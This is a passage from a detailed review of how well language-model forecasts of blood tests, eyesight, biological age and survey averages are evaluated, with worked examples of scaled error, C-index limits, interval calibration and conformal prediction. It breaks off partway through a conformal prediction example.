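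DT-GPT's training also carried over poorly to other tests. Makarov and colleagues used DT-GPT to forecast 69 laboratory values that it had not been trained to forecast, and trained a separate LightGBM model for each. DT-GPT did better than LightGBM on 13 of the 69. Eleven of those 13 were strongly correlated with one of DT-GPT's training targets, and some were nearly the same measurement, such as neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) counted by another method.

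### What a scaled error of 0.87 means

*TwinWeaver* (Makarov, Bordukova and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to 93,054 American patients in 20 cancer categories. The team's open-source software, also called TwinWeaver, turns patient records into text. They used it to train a model called Genie Digital Twin, starting from the open model Llama 3.1 8B. Genie forecasts blood test results up to 13 weeks ahead, a period that matters for judging a treatment's effects and side effects.

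Their main measure was the *mean absolute scaled error* (MASE), which compares the forecasts with simply repeating the last known value. For one blood test, it is

MASE = sum of |measured value − forecast| ÷ sum of |measured value − last known value|

Both sums run over all patients and all forecast weeks. A MASE of 1 means that the model did no better than assuming nothing would change, and lower is better. (The usual version of MASE divides by how much each patient's own values varied in the past, which works badly for patients with short or very stable records.)

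In an invented example, a patient's last platelet count before a new treatment was 250, in the usual units of billions per litre:

| Week | Measured count | Error of repeating 250 | Model's forecast | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 40 | 245 | 35 |
| 4 | 130 | 120 | 230 | 100 |
| 7 | 210 | 40 | 249 | 39 |
| Total | | 200 | | 174 |

The scaled error is 174/200, or 0.87. The forecasts were off by 58 on average, compared with 67 for repeating the last count. The model came closer every time, but its forecast of 230 in week 4 missed a fall to 130, which is below the normal range.

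Genie's median MASE over all blood tests and cancers was also 0.87, and the best conventional method's was 0.97. Genie's typical error was therefore 13% smaller than that of a forecast of no change. The ratio for any one patient could be far better or worse, because the published figure pools all patients, and those whose values change a lot dominate both sums. If a patient's count stays at exactly 250, repeating the last value has no error, and any forecast of a change is worse. The ratio also doesn't show how large the errors are, which a doctor needs to know. A MASE of 0.87 could mean that Genie's average error was about 9 platelets when the no-change forecast's was 10, or 90 when it was 103.

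The comparison was uneven because the conventional methods were trained on 2,000 patients and Genie on more than 82,000. When Makarov and colleagues trained Genie on the same 2,000, it still beat the conventional methods, but by less. Fine-tuning again accounted for most of the performance. For the 30 most changeable blood tests in each cancer, Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning had median scaled errors of 1.03 to 1.10, worse than repeating the last value, while Genie's were 0.76 to 0.90.

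Makarov and colleagues also trained a version that explains its forecasts of neutrophil counts. Its scaled error was slightly higher, at 0.862 compared with 0.828. The model generates the forecast before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have produced the number. Its training explanations came from another language model, which had been given the true values.

### Forecasts for patients in new trials

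A model can do well on patients from the database it was trained on and fail on patients from elsewhere, as some of the models for brain haemorrhage did. Makarov and colleagues therefore tested Genie on data from two clinical trials of the cancer drug atezolizumab that were not used in its training. It forecast the results of 17 blood tests from what doctors knew at the start of treatment.

| Median scaled error | POPLAR (263 patients) | IMpower130 (680 patients) |
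|---|---|---|
| Genie, fine-tuned further on two other trials | 0.883 | 0.754 |
| Best conventional method, trained on the same two trials | 0.936 | 0.840 |
| Genie without any trial data | 0.947 | 0.874 |
| Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning | 1.164 | 1.126 |

Without any trial data, Genie came close to a conventional method trained for the purpose, and with the extra training it was clearly better. However, one of the two trials used for the extra training compared the same two drugs as POPLAR, and the other shared treatments with IMpower130, so the results are better evidence of how well Genie forecasts for new patients than for new drugs.

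Fine-tuning a model this way is risky for a hospital with few patients. When the researchers fine-tuned Genie on small samples from one trial, its errors at first rose above those of the version without any trial data. It improved consistently with about 64 samples per blood test. With only ten or twenty patients, as in Bigan and Dufour's study, putting examples in the prompt may be safer.

### Comparing the error with a change that matters

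A patient cannot tell from a ratio or an error in standard deviations whether a forecast is accurate enough to use. Forecasts of eyesight are easier to judge because researchers measure eyesight in letters read from a chart, on a scale from 0 to 100, and treat a change of 5 to 15 letters as clinically meaningful.

Belligoli, Makarov and colleagues (2026), in *OphthaDT*, fine-tuned MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, on records from four trials with 3,220 patients. The patients had one of two diseases that damage the centre of the retina: neovascular age-related macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels leak, or diabetic macular oedema, a swelling caused by diabetes. The model forecast their eyesight for up to 100 weeks from the start of treatment. These are the average errors in letters:

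| Week | Macular degeneration, OphthaDT | Macular degeneration, linear model | Diabetic oedema, OphthaDT | Diabetic oedema, linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.13 | 6.19 | 5.62 | 5.61 |
| 24 | 7.02 | 7.16 | 6.23 | 5.84 |
| 52 | 8.34 | 8.55 | 7.37 | 7.17 |
| 100 | 9.82 | 10.12 | 9.23 | 9.00 |

Even at week 8, the average error is larger than the smallest change that matters. Suppose a patient with macular degeneration reads 60 letters today and the model forecasts 68 after a year. A gain of 8 letters would matter, but it is only about as large as the average error.

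The average error also gives a rough prediction interval. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error, or 10.5 letters at week 52. The 95% interval for this patient then runs from about 48 to 88 letters, which includes both a serious loss of sight and a very large gain. On the same assumption, about 63% of one-year forecasts would miss by more than 5 letters and 15% by more than 15. This accuracy may be good enough for simulating the average result of a trial, where individual errors partly cancel out, but it is not much use for telling a patient whether they will still be able to read.

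The linear model in the table, an ordinary regression, beat OphthaDT at all four times for diabetic oedema and lost by 0.06 to 0.30 letters for macular degeneration. Belligoli and colleagues report that OphthaDT reduced error by 6.0% for macular degeneration, but that is an average over three comparison methods. Against the linear model alone, the reduction was 2.1%. They give no significance tests, and the test set had only about 320 patients across both diseases. Their explanation is that language models gain an advantage when a disease takes a more erratic course. That could be right, but such small differences across two diseases are weak evidence for it.

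### Averaging away the spread

The interval of 48 to 88 letters uses the same average error for every patient. A language model could in principle improve on this by generating many forecasts for each patient, since their spread might show which patients' results are hard to predict. All three projects sample several forecasts per patient but keep only the mean. DT-GPT averages 30 forecasts and OphthaDT averages 10, while *TwinWeaver* does not state the number for Genie.

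Averaging a model's repeated forecasts gives a steadier result but can remove the most useful information. In an invented example, 20 of a model's 30 forecasts put a patient's neutrophil count at 4.0 and the other ten put it at 0.7. The mean is 2.9, which is within the normal range of 1.8 to 7.5 but matches none of the forecasts. A doctor who saw only the mean would not know that a third of the forecasts showed a dangerously low count.

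In both of the larger studies, the average of a patient's forecasts missed some changes in test results. Makarov and colleagues report that DT-GPT's worst forecasts were often for patients whose 30 forecasts disagreed widely, and that the mean missed important changes. In examples from Genie, individual forecasts included a spike in one patient's blood test and a dip in another's, but the average missed both.

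Averaging may also partly explain why DT-GPT could not predict severe anaemia. The mean of several forecasts is never as extreme as the most extreme of them, so it rarely crosses the threshold for a dangerous result. DT-GPT's AUC was 0.793 for mild anaemia but 0.506, no better than chance, for haemoglobin below 7.5 g/dL. For high white cell counts its AUC was 0.578, lower than the 0.616 achieved by repeating the last value. Makarov and colleagues instead attribute the failure on severe anaemia to rarity, as only 1.2% of the haemoglobin values were that low, though both causes may contribute. They also removed or capped results more than about three standard deviations from the average before the analysis, so the published errors partly leave out the most extreme values.

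The DT-GPT paper reports that picking the best of the model's 30 forecasts for each patient would have cut the error for lung cancer by 26%, to 0.40. But picking the best forecast requires knowing the true values, and doing so would reduce the error of any varied set of guesses, even random ones. The 0.40 is therefore a limit that no real method of choosing could be expected to reach.

None of the three papers reports coverage or publishes ranges for individual patients' forecasts. The DT-GPT article mentions that its multiple forecasts could be used to estimate uncertainty, but it does not test any such estimates. The closest it comes is comparing the distribution of all forecasts with the distribution of all measured values. The two matched more closely for DT-GPT than for any other method, but this does not measure coverage. If someone shuffled a perfect set of forecasts among the patients,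 the distributions would still match exactly, but almost every patient's forecast would be wrong.

*TwinWeaver* comes a little closer to measuring calibration. The researchers also trained Genie to predict which fifth of a blood test's range a future value would fall into. They could have compared the probabilities of the five answers with the actual results, but they left that for future work.

A basic check would cost very little. If the measured value behaves like one more draw from the model's own distribution, it is equally likely to take any place in the order when someone sorts it together with M forecasts. It is then the lowest or the highest in 2 cases out of M + 1, and it should fall between the lowest and highest forecast with probability

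(M − 1)/(M + 1)

If the forecasts were well calibrated, about 94% of measured values would fall between the lowest and highest of DT-GPT's 30 forecasts, and about 82% between the lowest and highest of OphthaDT's 10. If only 60% did, the forecasts would be too similar to each other, and users would know not to trust their spread. This check requires only the individual forecasts and the measured values, and the researchers had both. Other work trains models to produce intervals directly, but this check would show whether the existing forecasts already provide usable intervals without that training.

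### Event scores built for ranking

Genie also predicts whether a patient will die, get worse, change treatment or develop metastases (new tumours elsewhere in the body) within a chosen period of up to two years. It has three possible answers: the event occurred, it did not occur, or it was "censored", meaning that the patient changed treatment or the record ended first. The software takes the average log-probability per token of each answer, L, and calculates

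score = exp(L for "occurred") ÷ sum of exp(L) over the three answers

The result lies between 0 and 1 and looks like a risk. But averaging over the tokens pushes all scores towards a third. Most of the words in the three answers are the same, and the model is nearly certain of those words whatever the patient's condition. Here are two invented patients, with answers 20 tokens long:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
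|---|---|---|
| Model's probability for the whole answer "occurred" | 10% | 60% |
| For "did not occur" | 85% | 35% |
| For "censored" | 5% | 5% |
| Score for "occurred" | 32% | 35% |
| Score after leaving out "censored" | 47% | 51% |

The score ranks B above A, which is enough for discrimination, but a family told "32%" and "35%" would think the two patients had nearly the same chances. Using the probabilities of the whole answers would avoid this distortion, but someone would still have to check them against outcomes.

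Censoring causes a second problem. A patient who will probably change treatment soon has a high probability of "censored", which lowers the score for death even if the patient is very ill. Makarov and colleagues offer a correction that leaves out the censored answer, as in the last row of the table. The correction assumes that censoring is unrelated to the patient's risk, which is doubtful in cancer, where doctors often change a treatment because it is failing.

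Makarov and colleagues then use isotonic regression to adjust the scores so that a patient's predicted risk never falls as the period gets longer. Isotonic recalibration uses the same procedure, but here it is fitted to one patient's scores over time, without known outcomes, so it cannot correct risks that are too high or too low overall. The two steps improved the Brier scores somewhat, but the researchers say that well-calibrated probabilities need further work.

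Most of the scores are useful for ranking patients. Genie's average C-index for survival, worsening disease and change of treatment was 0.703, compared with 0.662 for the best conventional method. In the two unseen trials it was 0.672 compared with 0.648, but this difference was not tested for significance because the samples were small.

The average of 0.703 excludes metastasis, for which Genie's C-index was 0.502, about what chance would give. A comparison method reached 0.563. Makarov and colleagues suggest a lack of data, since only three of the 20 cancer categories had records of metastasis. But two of the three were lung and breast cancer, among the largest in the database, and the three together included more than 33,000 patients. The recorded metastases may have been few or badly dated, or the text of the record may contain little that predicts them. Users couldn't detect the problem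 from the form of the score, because the software produces a number between 0 and 1 for metastasis just as it does for death.

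## Estimating biological age, a quantity with no direct measurement

Biological age is how far a person's body has aged, expressed in years. A 60-year-old in poor health might have a biological age of 68, and the difference of 8 years is called the *age gap*. No test can show whether an estimate of biological age is right, whereas a laboratory can check a forecast blood count within weeks. The review *Artificial intelligence approaches in biological age prediction* (2026) notes that biological age has no definitive ground truth. Researchers therefore check their estimates indirectly, mostly by seeing whether people with higher estimates die or fall ill sooner.

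### From a check-up report to an age

In *Large language model-based biological age prediction in large-scale populations* (2025), Li, Huang and colleagues used a general language model to estimate biological age from the results of ordinary health examinations. They wrote out each person's data as a text report. In the UK Biobank, a long-running study of British volunteers, the report covered basic information, lifestyle, physical examination, blood chemistry, blood counts, family history and medical history. A replication project registered with UK Biobank names the model as Llama 3 70B.

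The model estimated an overall age and separate ages for the heart and blood vessels, liver, lungs, kidneys, metabolism, and muscles and bones. To get a liver age, for example, the researchers told the model to assess the liver and gave it some background on how livers age. They did not train it on people with known biological ages, because nobody's biological age is known.

The study covered six cohorts totalling more than 10 million people, including 489,391 from the UK Biobank and a cohort from NHANES, a US national health survey. For death from any cause, the overall age had a C-index of 0.757, meaning that in about 76% of comparable pairs, the person who died sooner had the higher estimated age. It performed significantly better than telomere length (the length of the protective ends of chromosomes), a frailty index, eight epigenetic ages calculated from chemical marks on DNA, and four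 machine-learning models. Each extra year of age gap was associated with a 5.5% higher death rate (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 6.0%). The organ ages also predicted diseases of the corresponding organs better than machine-learning models did.

Some of that 0.757 reflects only chronological age, because older people die sooner. In *TGAge*, a study of Americans in assisted living, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that chronological age alone had a C-index of 0.628 for women and 0.677 for men. Their own estimate of biological age, which does not use a language model, reached 0.683 and 0.728. They also tested a method that they call LMAge and attribute to the 2025 study, and it did worse than chronological age. But they built it from ClinicalBERT, a much smaller and older model, so this result is weak evidence about how well the original method works.

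The language model also received more information than most of the measures it was compared with. A record of heart failure predicts death better than telomere length does, and Cheema, Boztepe and colleagues (2026), in *Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age*, call the model's strong results unsurprising for that reason. Li, Huang and colleagues partly answered this objection by removing medical history and socioeconomic data such as income from the reports of 53,704 people in the UK Biobank and 2,009 in NHANES. According to their supplement, the estimated age was still more strongly associated with most outcomes than the other measures.

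### Changing the prompt and the report

The supplement describes three further tests on UK Biobank data. In the first, the researchers shuffled the parts of the report nine times for each of 100,000 people, then calculated how closely the resulting sets of ages correlated and how well each set predicted disease and death. In the second, they prompted the model to write out its reasoning and list the key indicators before giving any ages. In the third, they gave it fewer indicators. They judged the second and third tests by the C-index.

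These are sensible tests of whether the ranking is stable, but they cannot show whether the estimated ages are. If the second prompt had added five years to every estimate, the C-index would have been the same, and if one order of the report had done so, its correlation with the other orders would not have changed. In Kuo's study of brain haemorrhage, changing the prompt barely affected the AUC but moved many patients across the 50% risk line. To rule out the same problem here, researchers would have to report how many years each person's estimate moved.

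### Why predicting death does not validate the years

Here are four invented people, all aged 60 when the model estimated their biological age:

| Person | Died after | Estimated age | Five years added | Age gap doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 years | 58 | 63 | 56 |
| B | 12 years | 62 | 67 | 64 |
| C | 14 years | 66 | 71 | 72 |
| D | 6 years | 71 | 76 | 82 |

The original estimates rank five of the six pairs correctly. They get B and C wrong because C has the higher estimated age but lived longer. Adding five years to every estimate leaves the order unchanged, so the C-index stays at 0.83. But person A's estimated age goes from two years below their real age to three years above it. Doubling the age gaps doesn't change the order of these four either, although it could in a group of people of different ages.

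The increase in death rate per year of age gap is slightly more informative. Adding five years to every estimated age doesn't change it either, but gaps that are too wide or too narrow do. If Li, Huang and colleagues had doubled every gap, each year of gap would have been associated with a 2.7% higher death rate instead of 5.5%.

That makes a rough check possible. Spiegelhalter (2016), in *How old are you, really?*, shows that the yearly risk of death in England and Wales rises by about 10% with each year of age after 30. If a year of age gap meant the same as a year of ordinary ageing, it should also go with a rise of about 10%. Cheema and colleagues give the corresponding figures for several other measures:

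| Measure | Rise in death rate per extra year | Years of ordinary ageing with the same rise |
|---|---|---|
| PhenoAge, from blood tests | 9% | 0.9 |
| Brain age, from MRI scans | 6% | 0.6 |
| Language model, from check-up reports | 5.5% | 0.6 |
| Retinal age, from photographs of the eye | 2% | 0.2 |

By this estimate, someone whose biological age the language model puts ten years above their actual age has the death rate of a person about six years older than they are. The comparison is crude because the studies covered different people, and because the brain and retina studies adjusted for risk factors such as smoking, which lowers the figure. PhenoAge probably comes closest to 10% because its developers built it from mortality data.

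A model can also have a smaller average error than another but rank patients less well. In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol how long cancer patients would live. For prostate cancer in one cohort, its average error, adjusted for patients who were still alive, was 5.5 years, compared with 6.6 years for a conventional model trained on similar patients. But the conventional model ranked patients better, with a C-index of 0.82 compared with 0.75. A study of biological age could have compared only the rankings, so the language model would have looked worse.

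### Defining the years so that they can be checked

Biological age has no ground truth partly because of how it is defined. *The AccelerAge framework* (Sluiskes, Goeman and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's biological age as the age at which an average member of a reference population has the same remaining life expectancy. In the paper's example, a heavy smoker aged 50 can expect to live another 20 years. The average man can expect another 20 years at 57, so the smoker's biological age is 57.

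TGAge uses risk instead of life expectancy:

age gap = log₂(person's risk of death ÷ expected risk for their age and sex) × years in which risk doubles

If the risk of death doubles every seven years, a resident with twice the expected risk is seven years "older", and one with four times the risk is 14 years older.

Under either definition, a biological age implies a death rate, which researchers can compare with actual deaths. Sluiskes and colleagues did this for two estimates of biological age based on blood measurements, using 42,649 people in the UK Biobank. They looked up each person's biological age in a national life table to get a five-year risk of death, sorted people into five groups by that risk and counted the deaths in each group. The two estimates ranked people about equally well, but one was better calibrated. The other set biological age equal to chronological age on average,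 although UK Biobank volunteers live longer than the general population and their biological ages should have been somewhat lower. This is the same kind of error as the five-year shift in the invented example, and the C-index could not detect it.

The choice of reference population can easily cause a shift of that size. Spiegelhalter describes a British calculator that rated almost everyone as younger than they were, often by about ten years, because it compared them with an average that included people who were already seriously ill. Heart age calculators often rate people as older than they are. *Should heart age calculators be used alongside absolute cardiovascular disease risk assessment?* (2018) gives the example of a 57-year-old woman with raised cholesterol. Her five-year risk of heart disease or stroke is low, at 4%, but her heart age is 64 because the calculator compares her with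 a woman with ideal risk factors. A language model's estimate of "64" is just as ambiguous unless the prompt names the comparison group.

Li, Huang and colleagues treat biological age as a latent variable, which a language model infers from what it learned about ageing in training. They see this as an advantage because conventional methods often learn to predict chronological age in healthy people and treat the error as a sign of faster or slower ageing. The better such a method predicts chronological age, the less its error may reveal about health. A language model avoids this problem, but it has no target for biological age in training, so its estimates in years are not tied to a particular scale. The replication project at UK Biobank plans to test calibration as well as the C-index, on at least 50,000 people.

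### What an interval around a biological age could mean

The coverage of an interval for biological age cannot be measured, because biological age has no direct measurement to check it against. If a model returned "66, with a 95% interval of 61 to 71", nobody could check whether 95% of such intervals contained the true value. Kriukov, Efimov and colleagues (2025), in *Do we actually need aging clocks?*, complain that nearly all published measures come without any interval. Adding one would help only if it were labelled with what it describes.

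The uncertainty reported with an estimate could describe how much the answer varies between runs, which can be very small compared with the error. When Zambrano Chaves and colleagues ran their survival estimates three times, the standard deviation of the answers for a single patient averaged 0.23 years, while the average error in the same cohort was 2.35 years for lung cancer and 5.5 years for prostate cancer. Laboratory measures are not necessarily more repeatable. Cheema and colleagues cite a study in which repeated measurements with one epigenetic clock differed by a median of 3.6 years.

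An interval could also describe agreement with another measure of ageing. Suppose that a language model's age estimates minus epigenetic ages fall between −8 and 10 years for 95% of people. Someone with an estimate of 66 could then expect an epigenetic test to give between 56 and 74. This range helps predict the epigenetic result, but neither number is the person's true biological age, and a wide range may only mean that the two methods measure different things. Kriukov and colleagues report that in CALERIE, a trial of long-term calorie restriction, two measures of ageing improved significantly and three others did not.

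Many papers give the average error against chronological age, which can be mistaken for a margin of error for biological age. A model that estimated everyone's chronological age perfectly would have an error of zero, but every age gap would also be zero, so the gaps would provide no information about health.

The most useful interval is one for the risk of a later event. Li, Huang and colleagues report a confidence interval of 5.0% to 6.0% for the increase in death rate per year of age gap, which implies a death rate 63% to 79% higher for a ten-year gap. If the death rate rises 10% with each year of ordinary ageing, that increase is equivalent to 5.1 to 6.1 years of ageing. The interval describes the average association across many people and cannot serve as a prediction interval for one person.

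### Using an index that has no true value

An estimate of biological age can be useful without a true value to check it against, provided the use depends only on how it ranks people. Doctors use frailty scores without asking what a patient's real frailty is, and a biological age can likewise identify people at high risk whatever its units mean. A clinic could offer a fuller examination to the 10% of patients with the largest age gaps, and adding five years to every estimate would not change who got one. Li, Huang and colleagues used the index in this way when they compared blood metabolites in the top and bottom tenths. Their findings may reflect existing disease as much as ageing, since Cheema and colleagues warn that the two are hard to separate.

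Even for such uses, Kriukov and colleagues ask why one should estimate an abstract age first when a model can predict death or disease directly. For example, a clinic that wants to find patients at high risk of dying could ask the model for that risk, then check the estimates against actual deaths and recalibrate them. A biological age has the advantage of summarising many risks in one number, and Li, Huang and colleagues used it in models for 270 diseases. Kriukov and colleagues accept it as a convenient summary for non-specialists, but consider current measures unreliable for personal predictions.

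The argument fails when the number of years itself matters. Good ranking does not justify telling a 60-year-old that they have the body of a 66-year-old, or starting a treatment at a biological age of 65, because a five-year shift in the estimate would change both the message and the decision. *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026) cites a systematic review in which telling people their heart age raised perceived risk and distress more than telling them their plain risk, with limited evidence that it did more to change behaviour.

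Good ranking also does not show that a treatment has slowed someone's ageing. If a patient's estimate falls from 66 to 63 after three months on a drug, the drug may have lowered the estimate by improving a few blood results, without lengthening the patient's life. Cheema and colleagues find little evidence so far that changes in one person's estimate reliably track the rate of ageing or respond to treatment. To test this, researchers would need trials that follow people long enough to compare changes in the estimate with later illness and death.

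## Ranges that models state, and how held-out cases correct them

Users can ask a language model for a range as well as a single number. For example, they can ask for a 95% interval for a patient's haemoglobin next month. Stated confidence scores for food had little relation to accuracy. Stated ranges are easier to check than such scores, because anyone with enough measured values can count how many fall inside their ranges and see whether the share is about 95%. If the ranges are too narrow, the same values can be used to calculate how much to widen them.

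### Averages in a health survey

A test of stated uncertainty has to avoid numbers that the model may have memorised. If a question asks what share of American adults have diabetes, a correct answer may only mean that the figure was in the training data. To avoid this, *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) used a program to generate health questions from 2017–2018 data from NHANES, the US health survey. The program picked up to three conditions at random and calculated an average for the people who met them. One question asks for the mean weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. The program skipped a combination if too few people met it or if it changed the average by less than 5%. Anyone with the survey data can calculate these averages, but probably nobody has published them. Of the 74 health questions, 60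 are of this kind and 14 are simpler averages for the whole survey, which are easier to memorise.

The models answered with a probability distribution, usually by choosing a bell curve or a similar shape and giving its centre and spread. Renda and colleagues scored it with the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here F(x) is the probability that the model gives to values up to x, and 1[x ≥ y] is 0 below the true value y and 1 from y upwards. The score is the area under the squared gap between these two curves, and it has the same units as the quantity being estimated. It is zero if the model puts all its probability on the true value. If the model gives a single number, the score equals the absolute error.

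Suppose the true mean weight of a group is 90 kg and a model's bell curve is centred on 84 kg:

| Standard deviation of the model's bell curve | CRPS |
|---|---|
| 0 kg (a point estimate) | 6.0 kg |
| 2 kg | 4.9 kg |
| 6 kg | 3.6 kg |
| 20 kg | 5.4 kg |

The score is best when the spread is about as large as the error, and it gets worse when the spread is too narrow or too wide.

To put the models' accuracy in perspective, Renda and colleagues compared it with that of small random samples. They drew 5, 10, 20 or 30 people from the group in question and estimated the average from those people alone. They then checked which estimate was closer to the true average. They also combined the model's distribution with the sample, to see whether this beat the sample alone. These are the health results for o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025:

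| | 5 people sampled | 10 people | 20 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model closer than the sample | 74.3% | 59.5% | 47.3% | 37.8% |
| Model and sample combined closer than the sample alone | 70.4% | 65.1% | 56.6% | 50.4% |

The model's estimate was therefore about as good as an average from 10 to 20 people. If weights in a group have a standard deviation of 20 kg, the average of 15 people has a standard error of about 5 kg. Such an estimate is useful to a researcher who has no data, but it added almost nothing to data from 30 people.

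The models' distributions did worse than the estimates at their centres. On the health questions, o4-mini's CRPS was 17% worse than that of the five-person sample, and GPT-4o's was 86% worse. The two results can differ because a count of wins ignores the size of the losses, and because the CRPS also penalises a spread that is too narrow. For the best models, somewhat more than 80% of the true health averages lay within two standard deviations of the centre, whereas a bell curve would have 95% there. The spread was still somewhat informative, because the models tended to be less certain on the health questions where their errors were larger.

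The models were prompted to describe uncertainty about the average, not the variation between people, so even a well-calibrated range from this test would be much too narrow for a single patient.

### Intervals for orders of magnitude

Fermi questions ask for a rough estimate of a quantity few people have looked up, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built the FermiEval benchmark from 1,000 of these questions, taken from Science Olympiad, an American school competition. Every answer is a power of ten (10¹³ for the pennies). The researchers asked small models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, for a range, from a lowest to a highest power of ten, that would contain the answer with a given probability. They used half of the questions to fit corrections to these ranges and the other half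 for testing.

On average, the 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level barely changed coverage. For example, GPT-4o mini's was 63% for 90% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals. The answer key is a set of rough estimates, so errors in it may account for some of the misses, but they could hardly explain a shortfall of 34 percentage points.

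To take width into account as well as coverage, Epstein and colleagues used the *interval score*, or Winkler score, for which lower is better:

score = (U − L) + (2/α) × distance from the answer to the interval

L and U are the lower and upper bounds, and α is the share of misses allowed, which is 0.01 for a 99% interval. The distance is zero if the interval contains the answer. On FermiEval, an interval from 10⁴ to 10⁶ has a width of 2. If the answer is 10⁷, that interval scores 2 + 200 × 1, or 202, while an interval from 10³ to 10⁸ scores only 5. The narrower interval would have scored 22 as a 90% interval.

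The factor 2/α makes honest bounds the best choice. Raising the upper bound by one unit adds 1 to the penalty for width but subtracts 2/α from the penalty for a miss whenever the answer lies beyond it. The change is worthwhile if the probability of such an answer is more than α/2. The best 99% interval therefore leaves a 0.5% chance of a miss on each side.

Epstein and colleagues also tried deriving the interval from GPT-4o mini's token probabilities. They had the model answer with a single power of ten and looked up the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. They added powers of ten, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passed the target, then used the lowest and highest as the bounds.

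| Coverage requested | Coverage of stated intervals | Coverage from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

Coverage improved, but at the 90% level the interval score worsened from 27.9 to 33.3 because the wider ranges added more to the score than the better coverage removed. At the 99% level the score improved from 238 to 191. The method requires no known answers, but the researchers could not try it on the other commercial models because their providers did not reveal enough token probabilities.

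Why would coverage stay near 65% whatever level the prompt asks for? Epstein and colleagues suggest that the model has a reasonable distribution over possible answers but, in each reply, works from only a random slice of it, which they call a perception tunnel. If the slice contains a share β of the probability, an interval meant to have coverage 1 − α actually has

coverage = β × (1 − α)

This caps coverage at β. With β at 0.65, it gives 59%, 62% and 64% for the three levels in the table, close to the measured values for stated intervals.

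If this theory is right, a user could correct the intervals without any known answers. The user would ask for a 90% interval many times, then take the value that 5% of the lower bounds fall below and the value that 5% of the upper bounds exceed. Epstein and colleagues prove that these two values approach the correct bounds of the model's full distribution, but they report no test of the method. The method also can't help if the full distribution is in the wrong place. A model that is consistently wrong, as Claude was about the cheese sandwich, would probably give consistently wrong bounds.

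Neither benchmark concerns individual patients, and the models they tested are now old.

### Tests on newer models

Newer models still state ranges that are too narrow. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 95% intervals around 400 statistics. Half of these came from NHANES and a database of blood pressure, diabetes and obesity in different countries. The intervals contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning the researchers allowed. Coverage was about 43% for Claude Opus 4.5, 20% for GPT-5.2 and under 10% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning made the intervals wider, but coverage across all models did not improve significantly.

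Bias explains part of the shortfall. For percentages from NHANES, the models' median estimate was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. A narrow interval around an estimate that is far too low will almost always miss the true value. In a small trial with 25 questions from each dataset, web search brought the models closer to the truth on only 25% of the NHANES comparisons.

Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, found much better coverage when they asked models for 90% intervals for 1,000 quantities in the news. The true values became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models could search a collection of earlier articles. Coverage was 79% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 76% for Grok 4, 75% for GPT-5.4 and 62% for the weakest of the eleven models. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally did better than their predecessors.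 Coverage was mostly above 80% for values between 1 and 10 but below 65% for values over 100,000.

Coverage also varied with the details of the request. GPT-5.4's coverage was 68% when the prompt asked for an interval without naming a level, and 75% when the prompt asked for a 90% interval. In a comparison of three models, coverage fell further below the requested level as that level rose from 80% to 95%, much as on FermiEval. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, although it had made no consistent difference in the study by Hobor and colleagues.

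The gap between the two studies may come more from the questions than from the models. A news archive often contains last year's value for a quantity, but the average for an unusual group in a survey may never have been published. Clinical estimates could resemble either case. A model can estimate a patient's next haemoglobin value from previous ones, but it may have no such starting point for the carbohydrate in an unfamiliar dish. Only 7% of the questions in QuantSightBench were about science, health or the environment, and none of the four benchmarks described so far included questions about a patient.

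Researchers can test ranges against patient data. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) describes a test of 80% prediction intervals for 14 continuous variables at 1, 6, 24 and 72 hours. The researchers measured coverage before and after recalibration, and estimated the uncertainty in those figures by resampling whole patients, since several records from one patient are not independent. A chatbot's stated ranges could be tested in the same way.

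### Correcting a range with 20 patients

*Conformal prediction* uses cases with known outcomes to correct a model's ranges. It works without access to the model's internals and makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, adapted the usual version, *split* conformal prediction, to models that give a lower and an upper bound. For a language model, the steps are:

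1. Collect n patients with known true values who were not in the model's training data or among the examples in the prompt. Ask the model for a range for each of them.
2. Give each patient a score that says how far the true value y lies outside the range from L to U. If the value is inside, the score is negative, and its size is the distance to the nearer bound: score = max(L − y, y − U).
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in place k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
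4. Widen every new range by that score at both ends. If the score is negative, the range shrinks.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the standard proof. If a new patient comes from the same population as the n calibration patients, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted order. It is therefore no higher than the kth calibration score with probability k/(n + 1), which step 3 makes at least 1 − α. The widened range contains the true value exactly when the new score is no higher than the kth score, so coverage is also at least 1 − α. Without ties, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1).

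Suppose a model forecasts haemoglobin in grams per litre and states a 90% range for each of 20 past patients. One patient's range was 108 to 126 and the laboratory measured 133, so the score is 7. Another had a range of 100 to 118 and a measured value of 109, exactly in the middle, so the score is −9. These are all 20 scores in order:

−9, −8, −7, −6, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 13, 21

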